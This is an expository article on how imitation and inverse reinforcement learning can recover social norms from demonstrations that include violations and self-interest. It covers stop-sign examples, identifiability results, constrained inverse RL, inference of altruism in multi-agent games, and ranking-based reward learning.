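# Learning norms from demonstrations that include violations and self-interest

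## What demonstrations mix together, and what it means to recover a norm

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to behave from records of what people or other programs did. It suits skills that people can perform but struggle to describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Social rules can be just as hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the gap a driver should leave when merging onto a highway, which changes with speed, traffic and weather.

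But the people in the records do not always follow the rules. They cut corners, put themselves first, make mistakes, and behave better when somebody is watching. A norm is a group's shared rule about what is permitted or required, as opposed to one person's preference. Demonstrations are contaminated when part of them does not express the norm the system should learn. Recovering the norm means learning the shared rule itself, including how it applies in situations where the demonstrators broke it.

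### Copying behavior and explaining it

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions, and the demonstrator is the person or program whose behavior it records. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) divides imitation learning methods into those that learn how a demonstrator solves a task and those that learn why the demonstrator acts that way.

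Behavior cloning is the simplest "how" method. The system learns a policy, a rule π(a|s) that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, by minimizing the sum of −log π(a|s) over all recorded situation-action pairs. The best fit reproduces the frequencies in the data. If demonstrators took an action in 30% of the recorded cases of some situation, the fitted policy gives that action a probability of 30%, whether or not the action was admirable. Liu and colleagues note that small errors can also cascade once the system strays from the recorded path, and that a cloned policy is hard to transfer to an environment that works differently.

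Inverse reinforcement learning tries to explain observed behavior by finding a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that would make the behavior sensible for someone trying to maximize it. A system can then work out its own policy from the inferred reward, possibly in a new setting. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that standard methods search for a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, so bad behavior yields a reward that justifies it. Many different rewards can also fit the same demonstrations, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behavior optimal.

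A single reward function also combines everything a person responds to, so a driver's hurry and the rule about stopping end up in one number. A constraint represents the rule separately, as a limit on permitted actions. The agent maximizes its reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a threshold. If the threshold is the lowest possible cost, the constraint is hard and allows no exceptions. A higher threshold makes the constraint soft, so some runs may exceed the threshold as long as the average cost does not.

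A program can infer constraints by comparing the route an unconstrained agent would take with the route the demonstrators took. If the agent would cross a grid in a straight line but the demonstrators went around certain squares, the program marks those squares as forbidden, plans again, and repeats until the two routes match. This works if the demonstrators obeyed the constraint and the analyst already knows what they wanted. The methods that Liu and colleagues survey generally assume both, but the first assumption is false when the demonstrations include violations.

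Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, model a norm as a constraint that everyone in a setting shares, while desires differ from person to person, so observing different people can provide evidence about the same norm. In their study, 200 participants judged scenes such as a diner deciding whether to carry a tray back to the return station. Participants thought a tray-returning norm was less likely to exist when the diner left the tray, but more likely again when an onlooker then asked the diner to return it. Such a sanction, a visible penalty or expression of disapproval after a violation, gives information about the norm that the diner's action alone does not.

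Tan and Ong leave aside descriptive norms, meaning statistical regularities in what people do, because anyone can learn those directly by observation. Behavior cloning learns these regularities but misses injunctive norms, which are about what people should do, regardless of what most of them do.

### The standard model of noisy choice

Nobody acts optimally all the time, so inverse reinforcement learning needs some model of how people fall short. The usual one makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

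$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of action a in situation s, including later rewards, and β is the "rationality" parameter. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and favors the best action more strongly as β grows, always choosing it in the limit. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and about 95% of the time when β = 3.

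This model is called Boltzmann rationality, and *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies the same formula to demonstrations. To learn a reward, an analyst uses the formula to look for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. An occasional poor action has little effect on the inferred reward, because the model already gives such actions some probability.

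*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled argument for the exponential form. Suppose we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. Many probability distributions fit that description. The formula above is the one with maximum entropy, which means it adds no further assumptions about the choices, and its β falls as the margin widens. The model therefore suits an analyst who has no idea in which direction people err, whereas an analyst studying norm violations usually has a fairly good idea.

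### Four ways data depart from a norm

The most obvious source of contamination is people deliberately breaking a norm for their own gain. For example, a driver who sees a stop sign and an empty road might roll through to save a few seconds.

A related but broader problem is that people act in their own interest when a norm requires sacrifice. Someone who gives little to a common fund may break no explicit rule and still give less than the group thinks is right. Violations and self-interest overlap, since the diner who leaves the tray both breaks a norm and saves a walk. But giving has no sharp threshold, so an observer cannot simply count violations.

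Honest errors look similar to violations in a recording but have different causes. In *Errors and violations on the roads* (1990), Reason, Manstead and colleagues asked 520 drivers how often they committed various lapses, errors and violations. Violations formed a separate factor from dangerous errors and from harmless lapses, and they declined with age while errors did not. Reason and colleagues conclude that violations need a social and motivational explanation, while errors should be explained by how a person processes information. These findings depend on drivers reporting their own behavior candidly. Direct observation suggests that oversight is rare, at least at stop signs. In *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, a 1960s study of three intersections in Berkeley, California, Feest noticed only one driver who seemed to have missed the sign.

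People also act differently when someone is watching. In Feest's daytime and nighttime observations combined, 21% of drivers with a passenger came to a full stop, compared with 10% of drivers who were alone. Being watched can bring people's behavior closer to the norm, which helps a system that should learn the norm but misleads one that should predict what people do alone. Experiments have found that people also change their behavior when they know they are training an AI.

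### Why error averages out and self-interest does not

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when a model trained by imitation can outperform the people it imitates. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of its demonstrators' action probabilities. If it samples from that average, it can never outperform the best demonstrator. If it always takes the most likely action, it in effect follows the demonstrators' majority vote.

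The vote removes random error. Suppose a demonstrator has four possible actions, and chooses completely at random 80% of the time and correctly otherwise. The demonstrator then takes the correct action 40% of the time, half of that by chance, and each wrong action 20% of the time. The correct action is therefore the most likely one, even though the demonstrator is wrong 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in chess. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of around 1500 when it almost always chose its most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which they attribute to less diversity in that group's moves.

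In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the averaging to 100 simulated demonstrators, who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. A model trained on their combined writings answered over 80% of the questions correctly. The simulated mistakes were independent, but Abreu and colleagues caution that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote cannot always help.

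Self-interested violations are shared in this way. They lean in the same direction and are concentrated where people gain by breaking the norm. At Feest's intersections, 78% of drivers came to a full stop when there was cross traffic and 15% when there was none. Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern* (2018) describes a similar pattern in New Zealand, where Andrew Gilbey and Kawtar Tani analyzed more than 2,000 filmed approaches to a stop sign. There, 68% of drivers stopped when there was conflicting traffic and 17% when there was none. Drivers also copied failures to stop. Only 11% stopped when the car ahead had not, while a car that did stop had no effect on the driver behind.

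A majority vote still works when violators are a minority in every situation. A low overall violation rate doesn't guarantee this, because violators can be rare in the data as a whole but form the majority at the empty intersections. In that case, collecting more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong behavior.

The noisy-choice model has trouble with this kind of regularity even when no norm is involved. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) imagine a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the reward is fixed and favors the short route, the model still predicts the short route on the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies, so past choices help predict later ones. It predicts the commuter's behavior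 well, but it doesn't determine whether the habit breaks a rule.

The simple model may be worth keeping. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisy-choice model with a β learned from data can approximate many known systematic biases, and that most of the harm comes from setting β too high. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for each human judgment. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias shaped the judgment, and β falls toward zero as that estimate rises. This helped even when biased answers outnumbered correct ones three to one, but the improvement depended on the language model's ability to tell the two apart using information from outside the judgments.

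### Ten drivers at a stop sign

A small example shows the difficulty. Ten drivers pass a stop sign on an empty road every day. The rule is to stop, but only three always do, and the other seven always roll through.

A cloned policy that samples its actions rolls through 70% of the time. One that takes the most likely action always rolls through, so it breaks the rule more often than the average driver. Neither policy has recovered the rule, even though three of the ten demonstrators followed it perfectly.

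Inverse reinforcement learning with noisy choice does no better if it treats the ten drivers as one population. For rolling to have a probability of 70%, β times the difference in value between rolling and stopping must equal ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Rolling is therefore worth 0.85 more than stopping if β = 1 and 8.5 more if β = 0.1. Changing β changes the size of this advantage but never makes stopping worth more. A method that infers hard constraints by assuming demonstrators always obey them fails even sooner, because the first car to roll through rules out the constraint.

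Keeping track of which driver did what helps a little. Over a ten-day recording, a driver who decided afresh each morning, with a 30% chance of stopping, would have about a six-in-a-million chance of stopping every day. Three drivers with spotless records therefore suggest two latent types (unobserved categories of demonstrator) rather than ten people making random slips. The records still do not show which type is following the norm. The other seven may be violators, or local custom may allow a slow roll and the three may be unusually timid. The three give up time for no visible benefit, like the diner who carries a tray across the room, and this is some evidence that they are following a norm. But that inference depends on their motives, and the same actions can fit more than one account of those motives. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data would single out one explanation.

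### How to tell whether a system has recovered the norm

Researchers use three main measures. The first is error against a known reward. For example, Brown and colleagues trained simulated robots on a reward they knew, saved the robots' clumsy early attempts as demonstrations, and hid the reward from the learning system. They could then measure how far the new robot traveled, the real aim of the task. For a norm, the corresponding check is whether the inferred reward or constraint matches the one the experimenter wrote down.

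The violation rate is the share of actions or runs in which a demonstrator or trained system breaks the true norm. Measuring it for a trained system requires running the policy, because a policy that predicts the demonstrators more accurately can break the norm more often. Among the ten drivers, a policy that always rolls matches the drivers 70% of the time but breaks the rule every time.

A new situation can expose a wrong rule that happened to fit the old ones. A system trained at open intersections may have learned to stop only for visible cross traffic. At a corner where a hedge hides the cross street, the actual rule still requires a stop, but a car following the learned rule would drive straight through. Laidlaw and Dragan note that reward-based models tend to transfer more easily than cloned policies, but a reward that favors rolling through will transfer just as readily as one that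 favors stopping.

Each measure needs an independent standard of what the norm is. In a simulation, the programmer supplies that standard and sometimes also makes the demonstrators behave in a way that suits the method. The simulated demonstrators in *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning rewards from several types of feedback, follow the noisy-choice formula itself, so good results with them are weak evidence that the method would work with people who err in some other way. Horter and colleagues could score their method because each of their test questions had an answer that was treated as correct.

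Records of real life rarely include anything like that. Feest counts a driver as complying only if the driver knows the norm, intends to conform and does conform, and a camera captures only the last. Feest therefore excluded drivers who had stopped for cross traffic, since they might have stopped without any sign. Even a clear written law may not settle what counts as a violation. Of the 391 remaining drivers, 14% made a full stop and 62% a rolling one, and Feest acknowledges that the "living law" of the road may permit the rolling stop. A trained car that rolled slowly through every empty intersection would have a violation rate of 100% under the California Vehicle Code and zero under the living law.

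## Theory: when behavior can separate norm-following from self-interest

Suppose someone can keep 10 coins, or share them and end up with 6. The local norm is to share. A selfish person cares only about coins but expects to lose 5, on average, for keeping them in front of others. A norm-follower expects the same penalty and also dislikes each violation as much as losing 5 more coins.

| | Keep, watched | Share, watched | Keep, unwatched | Share, unwatched |
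|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Norm-follower | 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 | 6 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 |

The selfish person and the norm-follower both share when somebody is watching. When nobody is, the selfish person keeps the coins and the norm-follower still shares. If the penalty is p and the inner cost is c, a person shares in public when p + c is more than 4, and in private when c alone is more than 4. However many times we see someone share in public, we learn only that p + c is more than 4, not whether c alone is.

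When choices are noisy, public behavior can distinguish the norm-follower from the selfish person only if the analyst already knows the rationality parameter β. With β = 1, the selfish person shares 73% of the time when watched and the norm-follower 99.8%, because the norm-follower has more to lose by not sharing. But a selfish person with β = 6 also shares 99.8% of the time. Private behavior is more informative because the selfish person then shares less than half the time whatever β is, and the norm-follower more than half.

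People who share in private may be following a norm, or they may care about the recipient. Suppose the recipient gets the other 4 coins, and let w be the giver's altruism weight, meaning how much they value others' welfare relative to their own. Sharing is then worth 6 + 4w to the giver, and keeping everything is worth 10, so anyone with w above 1 shares in private without following any norm. If an experimenter doubles the gift to 8 coins, a weight above 0.5 is enough. Unwatched behavior can rule out pure self-interest, provided people believe they are unwatched, but separating norms from kindness requires varying more than whether people are watched.

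### Any goal can fit any behavior

The coin example assumes that people choose what they value most. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For every reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, since a planner can ignore its input and always output that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that the observed policy alone can't show which reward function the person has.

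The person who shares in public and keeps the coins in private may value coins and plan well, or may value sharing but give in to temptation when alone. They might even want to lose coins but plan so badly that they always choose the option that serves this goal worst. All of these accounts fit both the public and the private data. Observing the person in more settings doesn't help, because each account can be made to fit the new data by changing its assumptions about how the person plans. If a machine has to act without knowing which account is right, then for any policy it follows, some reward function that fits the data would make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

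When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. A program for any pair that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, because running the planner on the reward function yields the policy. But adding a few lines to the policy's shortest program produces a useless explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Useless explanations are therefore among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

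The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could give the sensible explanation the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer only a qualitative case that the sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones. They argue that it has to record how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice, and that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational.

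They propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. People constantly judge each other's motives, and their judgments often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. The noisy-choice formula is one such assumption. Tan and Ong's participants used another, that people disapprove of norm violations, when an onlooker asked the diner to return the tray. A sanction is also behavior, so an observer can infer a norm from it only by assuming something about why people sanction.

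Looking inside the decision-maker might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have estimated her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have guessed from his confident manner that his hand is better. Both lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could tell from the code which estimate she used, but only if the reader was sure that variables with names like "card estimate" meant what they seemed to mean.

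### Rewards that change without changing behavior

Now suppose the analyst does know how people plan, and that their choices follow the noisy-choice formula exactly. Many rewards still fit. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one can change a reward function without changing the best behavior, by adding a bonus for entering a situation and taking it back on leaving. This is reward shaping. If Φ(s) is the bonus attached to situation s, and γ is the discount factor (how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now), the shaped reward is

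$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Reward shaping can turn a norm-follower's reward function into a selfish person's without changing any choices. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, consider a norm-follower who feels immediate guilt for keeping the coins, which lowers the value of keeping by 4.5 to 5.5, while sharing is worth 6. Shaping can assign a bonus of 5 to the situation just after keeping. This adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for keeping, which cancels the guilt, and subtracts 5 from the reward at the next step. The shaped reward function describes someone who feels no guilt but expects a penalty of 5 one step later.

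Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains. For a policy π and known transition probabilities T, any choice of a function v, with one number for each situation, gives a reward that produces π:

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

A policy contains too few independent numbers to determine a reward function. With 100 situations and 5 actions, a reward function has 500 numbers, but a policy supplies only 400 independent ones, because the five probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The remaining 100 are the values of v(s), which is how good it is to be in situation s, counting everything that follows. The policy alone gives no information about these values. Cao and colleagues describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from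 future ones. For norms, this often means distinguishing guilt about the violation itself from fear of its later consequences.

### What a second situation can settle

Observing behavior under the same reward but with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues proved that such observations can determine the reward up to a constant, which has no effect on behavior. In the coin example, suppose γ falls to 0.5 because the penalty now takes much longer to arrive. The feared penalty is then worth only 2.5, so the selfish person keeps the coins for a value of 7.5. The norm-follower still shares because the inner cost is immediate.

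Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into something an analyst can calculate. Each environment leaves one unknown number per situation, or 2|S| unknowns for two environments with |S| situations. But both environments must yield the same reward for every situation and action, and this gives a set of linear equations. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

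$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and each matrix T holds the transition probabilities for one of the m actions in one of the two environments. The rank is the number of independent equations, so the condition means that only the harmless constant remains undetermined. The condition fails when the environments are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this happens when one shaping in the first environment and another in the second produce the same new reward.

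Rolland and colleagues proved that in some environments the full reward stays ambiguous, however many demonstrators there are. This happens when part of the situation changes by itself, unaffected by anyone's actions or by the rest of the situation. Typical examples are weather and onlookers who come and go at random. An analyst can then learn how onlookers change what a person does, but not how much the person likes or dislikes being watched. This ambiguity is harmless until someone uses the learned reward in a robot that can choose when to work. Such a robot might seek out or avoid onlookers for no good reason.

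Analysts can also restrict which rewards they consider, for example to weighted sums of a few chosen features such as coins received and norms broken. Rolland and colleagues show that fewer features make the weights easier to identify. But the analyst has to name the norm in advance, and if it isn't on the list, the analysis attributes its effect to whichever listed features resemble it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead describes the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions, rather than adding assumptions until only one reward fits. The public coin data show only that p + c exceeds 4.

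Using a second environment also requires assuming that people want the same things in both. If an audience reminds people of a norm they would otherwise have forgotten, their internal penalty for breaking it differs between public and private, so the comparison mixes two reward functions.

### Prices and prohibitions

The norm-follower in the coin example suffers an inner penalty for breaking the norm. Other people treat a norm as a limit they won't cross. Both kinds of person share when 10 coins are at stake. When 20 are at stake, keeping them is worth 15 to someone whose penalty is 5, so that person breaks the norm, while someone who treats the norm as a limit still shares.

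Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this equivalence. Under mild conditions, which noisy choice helps to satisfy, an agent with reward r and a limit on its expected cost ψ behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with reward r − ξψ, for some penalty weight ξ. This weight depends on the situation. It is just large enough to keep the agent within the limit, so it must be larger when exceeding the limit would bring more reward. They also show that a learned reward is guaranteed to work under new transition probabilities and new constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

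Without noise, the penalty can fail even in the original environment. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the fact that when a limit applies on average, the best policy may involve chance. For example, a driver in a hurry whose limit allows rolling through half of all stop signs does best by rolling half the time. A reward alone can make that policy optimal only if it makes rolling and stopping equally good, and then rolling every time is optimal too. Lindner and colleagues also proved that when two people obey the same constraint but want different things, there may be no single penalty that explains both, even if the analyst knows what each wants.

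Researchers usually respond by assuming that either the reward or the constraints are known. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) assume that the reward is known because it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint or pursuing a reward. Liu and colleagues warn that inferring both together greatly increases the ambiguity. But assuming a known reward is a serious limitation for studying self-interest, since what people want for themselves is often what we need to infer.

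Lindner and colleagues don't need to know the rewards, but they assume that every demonstrator obeys the shared constraints, whatever else they want. If two policies keep their average costs within the limits, so does any mixture of the two. The set of all mixtures of the demonstrated policies is therefore safe, and without further assumptions no larger set is guaranteed to be. This holds even if the demonstrators pursue their goals clumsily. But the guarantee fails if even one demonstrator violates the constraints, because that demonstrator's policy is included in the set as if it were safe. In the example of the ten drivers at the stop sign, always rolling through would count as allowed.

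Newer methods have the same weakness. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers shared hard constraints and latent types of demonstrators with different preferences, without labels for who belongs to which type. But its candidate constraints include only situations that no demonstrator visited.

### Separating altruism from personal interest

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, address self-interest directly, and they assume neither that anyone behaves well nor that the analyst knows what people want. Their version of a second environment is a change of company. In a group of n agents, agent i maximizes

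$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i\, m_i$$

The intrinsic reward r_i is what the agent wants for itself, and it depends only on the situation and the agent's own action. The average intrinsic reward of the other n − 1 members is m_i, and λ_i is the agent's altruism weight. An agent with λ = 0 ignores everyone else. One with λ = 1 cares about m_i as much as about its own reward, and one with λ = −1 counts any gain in m_i as an equal loss.

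A cook keeps passing tomatoes to a colleague who loves making soup. The cook may enjoy passing tomatoes, or may want the colleague to be happy. If the next colleague cares only about delivering finished dishes and the cook starts passing plates, altruism explains the cook's behavior with both colleagues, while a fondness for tomatoes explains it only with the first.

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each group settles into a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent follows the noisy-choice formula given how the others behave. If the analyst observes only one group, reward shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous even when all the altruism weights are known. But an agent's companions are part of its environment, since their actions help determine what happens next, so companions who behave differently change the transition probabilities it faces. Two groups count as sufficiently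 different for an agent if those probabilities pass the rank test that Rolland and colleagues use for two environments.

The main theorem concerns n + 1 agents who play in groups of n. If the analyst observes every agent in two groups, and each agent's two groups pass the rank test, the agents' behavior determines every altruism weight exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. When the groups are pairs, it can be enough to observe Ann with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Ann with Cara.

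If the analyst had the wrong weight for Ann, something else would have to change to compensate. Changing her value function, the v of the earlier formula, can't correct the error, because the rank condition allows v to shift only by a constant, while the error varies with how well her partner is doing. Changing her intrinsic reward can't either, because she has only one and her two partners would require different corrections. Rescaling what the partners want also fails, because the analyst sees them in other pairs, where the rescaled interests would predict different behavior. The written proof rules out each change separately and then concludes that no combination of them works, but it doesn't spell out that last step.

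### Tests on random games and antisocial cooks

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on simulated agents whose rewards and altruism weights they had chosen. Their main method estimates which policies could have produced the demonstrations, then favors rewards under which those policies are close to the noisy best response. An alternative method assumes exact equilibrium play and looks directly for rewards that make the demonstrations probable. Both methods are Bayesian, so they start with a prior (initial probabilities for the possible rewards and weights) and update it with the data.

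The main benchmark used randomly generated three-player games with 512 situations and five actions. Four agents, with altruism weights ranging from −5 to 5, could form four different groups of three. The methods received 200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided among the four, so the amount of data was the same. On a scale where 1 is the expected error of random guessing, the main method's altruism error was 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with four. Its error on intrinsic rewards with four groups was about a seventh of its error with one.

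The alternative method relied much less on having several groups. Its altruism error was 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what can be inferred from unlimited behavioral data without a prior. A prior can favor one explanation when several fit the behavior, and the simulated agents played the equilibrium that the method assumes. The method was less robust in four-player games, where its performance declined with more data, and it took about 16 times as long to run as the main method. The benchmark supports using several groups, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the method.

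A second test came closer to the problem of contaminated demonstrations. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen modeled on the video game *Overcooked*, where they could pass each other ingredients or block the pot. One chef wanted to deliver soup, another to cook it, and the third to do both. All were mildly antisocial, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, so the 1,000 demonstrations included no altruistic chef to copy.

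Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that combined the inferred intrinsic rewards with an altruism weight of their choosing. They compared it with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards, across the whole range from hostile to helpful. The measure was the error in how well the remaining chef fared:

| Method | Altruism error | Error in the chef's outcome |
|---|---|---|
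| Main method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Main method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| Rival reward-learning method, one pair | 0.080 | 0.450 |
| Behavior cloning | – | 0.548 |

Setting the rival method's AI partner to be more altruistic did not help the chef, and in some cases made the chef do worse, because the partner was serving interests that the method had inferred incorrectly. The main method with three pairs stayed close to the ideal throughout. This is encouraging for learning from flawed people, because the method inferred what the chefs wanted well enough to help them, even though none of the chefs had been helping each other.

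### Assumptions that real groups may break

The theorem requires each agent's altruism weight to stay the same in every group. This assumption fails for people who are generous to friends and cold to strangers, because their weight changes when their partners change, and the method relies on it staying fixed across those changes. It also fails for people who are kinder when watched, unless their only reason is to avoid a penalty. In that case the model can treat the audience as part of the situation and the penalty as part of the intrinsic reward.

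Agents must also know what the others want. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who know each other, such as colleagues in a kitchen, but drivers at an intersection are usually strangers. A driver might wave through someone who wanted to wait, and an analyst who assumes the driver knew this would mistake the driver's wrong guess for hostility.

The theorem assumes that all agents share the same noise level and that the analyst knows it. The experiments estimated this level instead, but they still supplied the transition probabilities. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check in practice, especially when demonstrators play imperfectly. It has the same form as the condition of Rolland and colleagues, so it fails whenever something like the weather changes by itself. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover most outdoor settings.

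Both methods also struggled when the prior on intrinsic rewards was very tight or very loose. With an almost uniform prior, their estimates of those rewards were no better than guesses. Very random behavior was hard to interpret, and so was almost perfectly consistent behavior, because it shows which option a person prefers but not by how much.

Finally, an altruism weight is not a norm. Someone may divide coins equally because that is the rule, without caring about the recipient, and the model doesn't represent this motive separately. In the kitchen experiment, the demonstrations revealed what each chef wanted, but the experimenters chose how altruistic the AI partner should be. A group's norm about how much its members owe each other would have to be learned from other evidence.

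### Constraints that include the point of no return

Even demonstrators who never break a rule can mislead a system about what the rule is. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who steers through a forest without hitting a tree. The true constraint covers only the places where trees stand, but a careful driver also never heads for a tree at a speed and distance that make a crash unavoidable. In control engineering, the backward reachable tube is the set of all situations in which failure has occurred or can no longer be avoided.

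Qadri and colleagues proved that the best way to drive while avoiding the trees is also the best way to drive while avoiding the whole tube, because anyone who enters the tube will hit a tree. Perfect demonstrations therefore can't distinguish the two constraints. A common learning method scores each situation by the logarithm of how often an unconstrained learner visits it divided by how often the demonstrators do. The score is infinite where the demonstrators never go. If optimization is perfect and the demonstrators vary their behavior enough to cover every safe situation, the situations with infinite scores are exactly those in the tube.

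The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle, one able to change speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. They trained a constraint on roughly 200 demonstrations from each car. The constraint learned from the agile car roughly matched the obstacle, while the one learned from the sluggish car was clearly larger and resembled the separately computed tube. The researchers suggest that earlier studies missed the difference because they used agile systems, for which the tube and the obstacle nearly coincide.

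A truck driver who must not hit the vehicle ahead leaves a long gap because trucks brake slowly. A system trained on truck driving might learn the long gap as the rule and apply it to a small car, which would be overcautious but safe. Transfer from a very agile vehicle to a slower one works well because the learned constraint is close to the true one, and the slower vehicle's planner can add its own safety margin. If the original vehicle was only moderately agile, the learned constraint already includes a margin, and the slower vehicle's planner adds another.

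Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different abilities, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the situations that all of them forbid. Because only the margins around the trees differ between vehicles, the overlap should approach the true constraint. The proposal still depends on demonstrators who never violate the constraint. If violations raise the rate of visits to a forbidden situation from zero to a thousandth of the unconstrained learner's rate, the situation's score falls from infinity to about 7. The analyst then needs a cutoff to keep the situation forbidden, and a good cutoff depends on the unknown violation rate. Taking the overlap makes this worse, because a forbidden situation drops out if drivers of even one type of vehicle enter it often enough.

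## Tests of learning from ranked demonstrations

Many methods for learning constraints fail if even one demonstrator breaks the rule. Methods that learn from ranked demonstrations can handle violations because someone tells the system which demonstrations are better, so the bad ones show it what to avoid. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on software tasks with a known score.

The best-known method is T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues published in 2019. Someone first collects demonstrations and ranks them from worst to best. A neural network then learns a reward function that gives higher total reward to higher-ranked demonstrations. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize that reward.

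To fit the reward, T-REX minimizes a pairwise ranking loss. If R(τ) is the total reward of demonstration τ, and τᵢ ≺ τⱼ means that τⱼ ranks higher, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{\exp R(\tau_j)}{\exp R(\tau_i) + \exp R(\tau_j)}$$

The fraction is the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, applied to a choice between two whole demonstrations. A pair with equal totals adds 0.69 to the loss, while a pair whose better demonstration has a total 3 higher adds only 0.05. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any unranked behavior, but it has a high loss here because it ties every pair.

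### Three drives

Suppose drive A makes 10 units of progress with no violations, B makes 10 with two violations, and C makes 4 with none. Someone ranks them A, B, C. If the reward is progress minus a penalty c for each violation, the totals are 10, 10 − 2c and 4. Ranking A above B requires c to be more than 0, and ranking B above C requires it to be less than 3. The ranking therefore shows that violations are bad, but it doesn't determine the size of the penalty within that range.

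Minimizing the loss gives a violation penalty of exactly 1.5, which puts B's total halfway between the other two. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) proved that this loss always places the middle of three ranked demonstrations at the midpoint. The 1.5 therefore comes from the formula, not from the ranker's beliefs. A car trained on this reward would break the rule whenever a violation gained it more than 1.5 units of progress.

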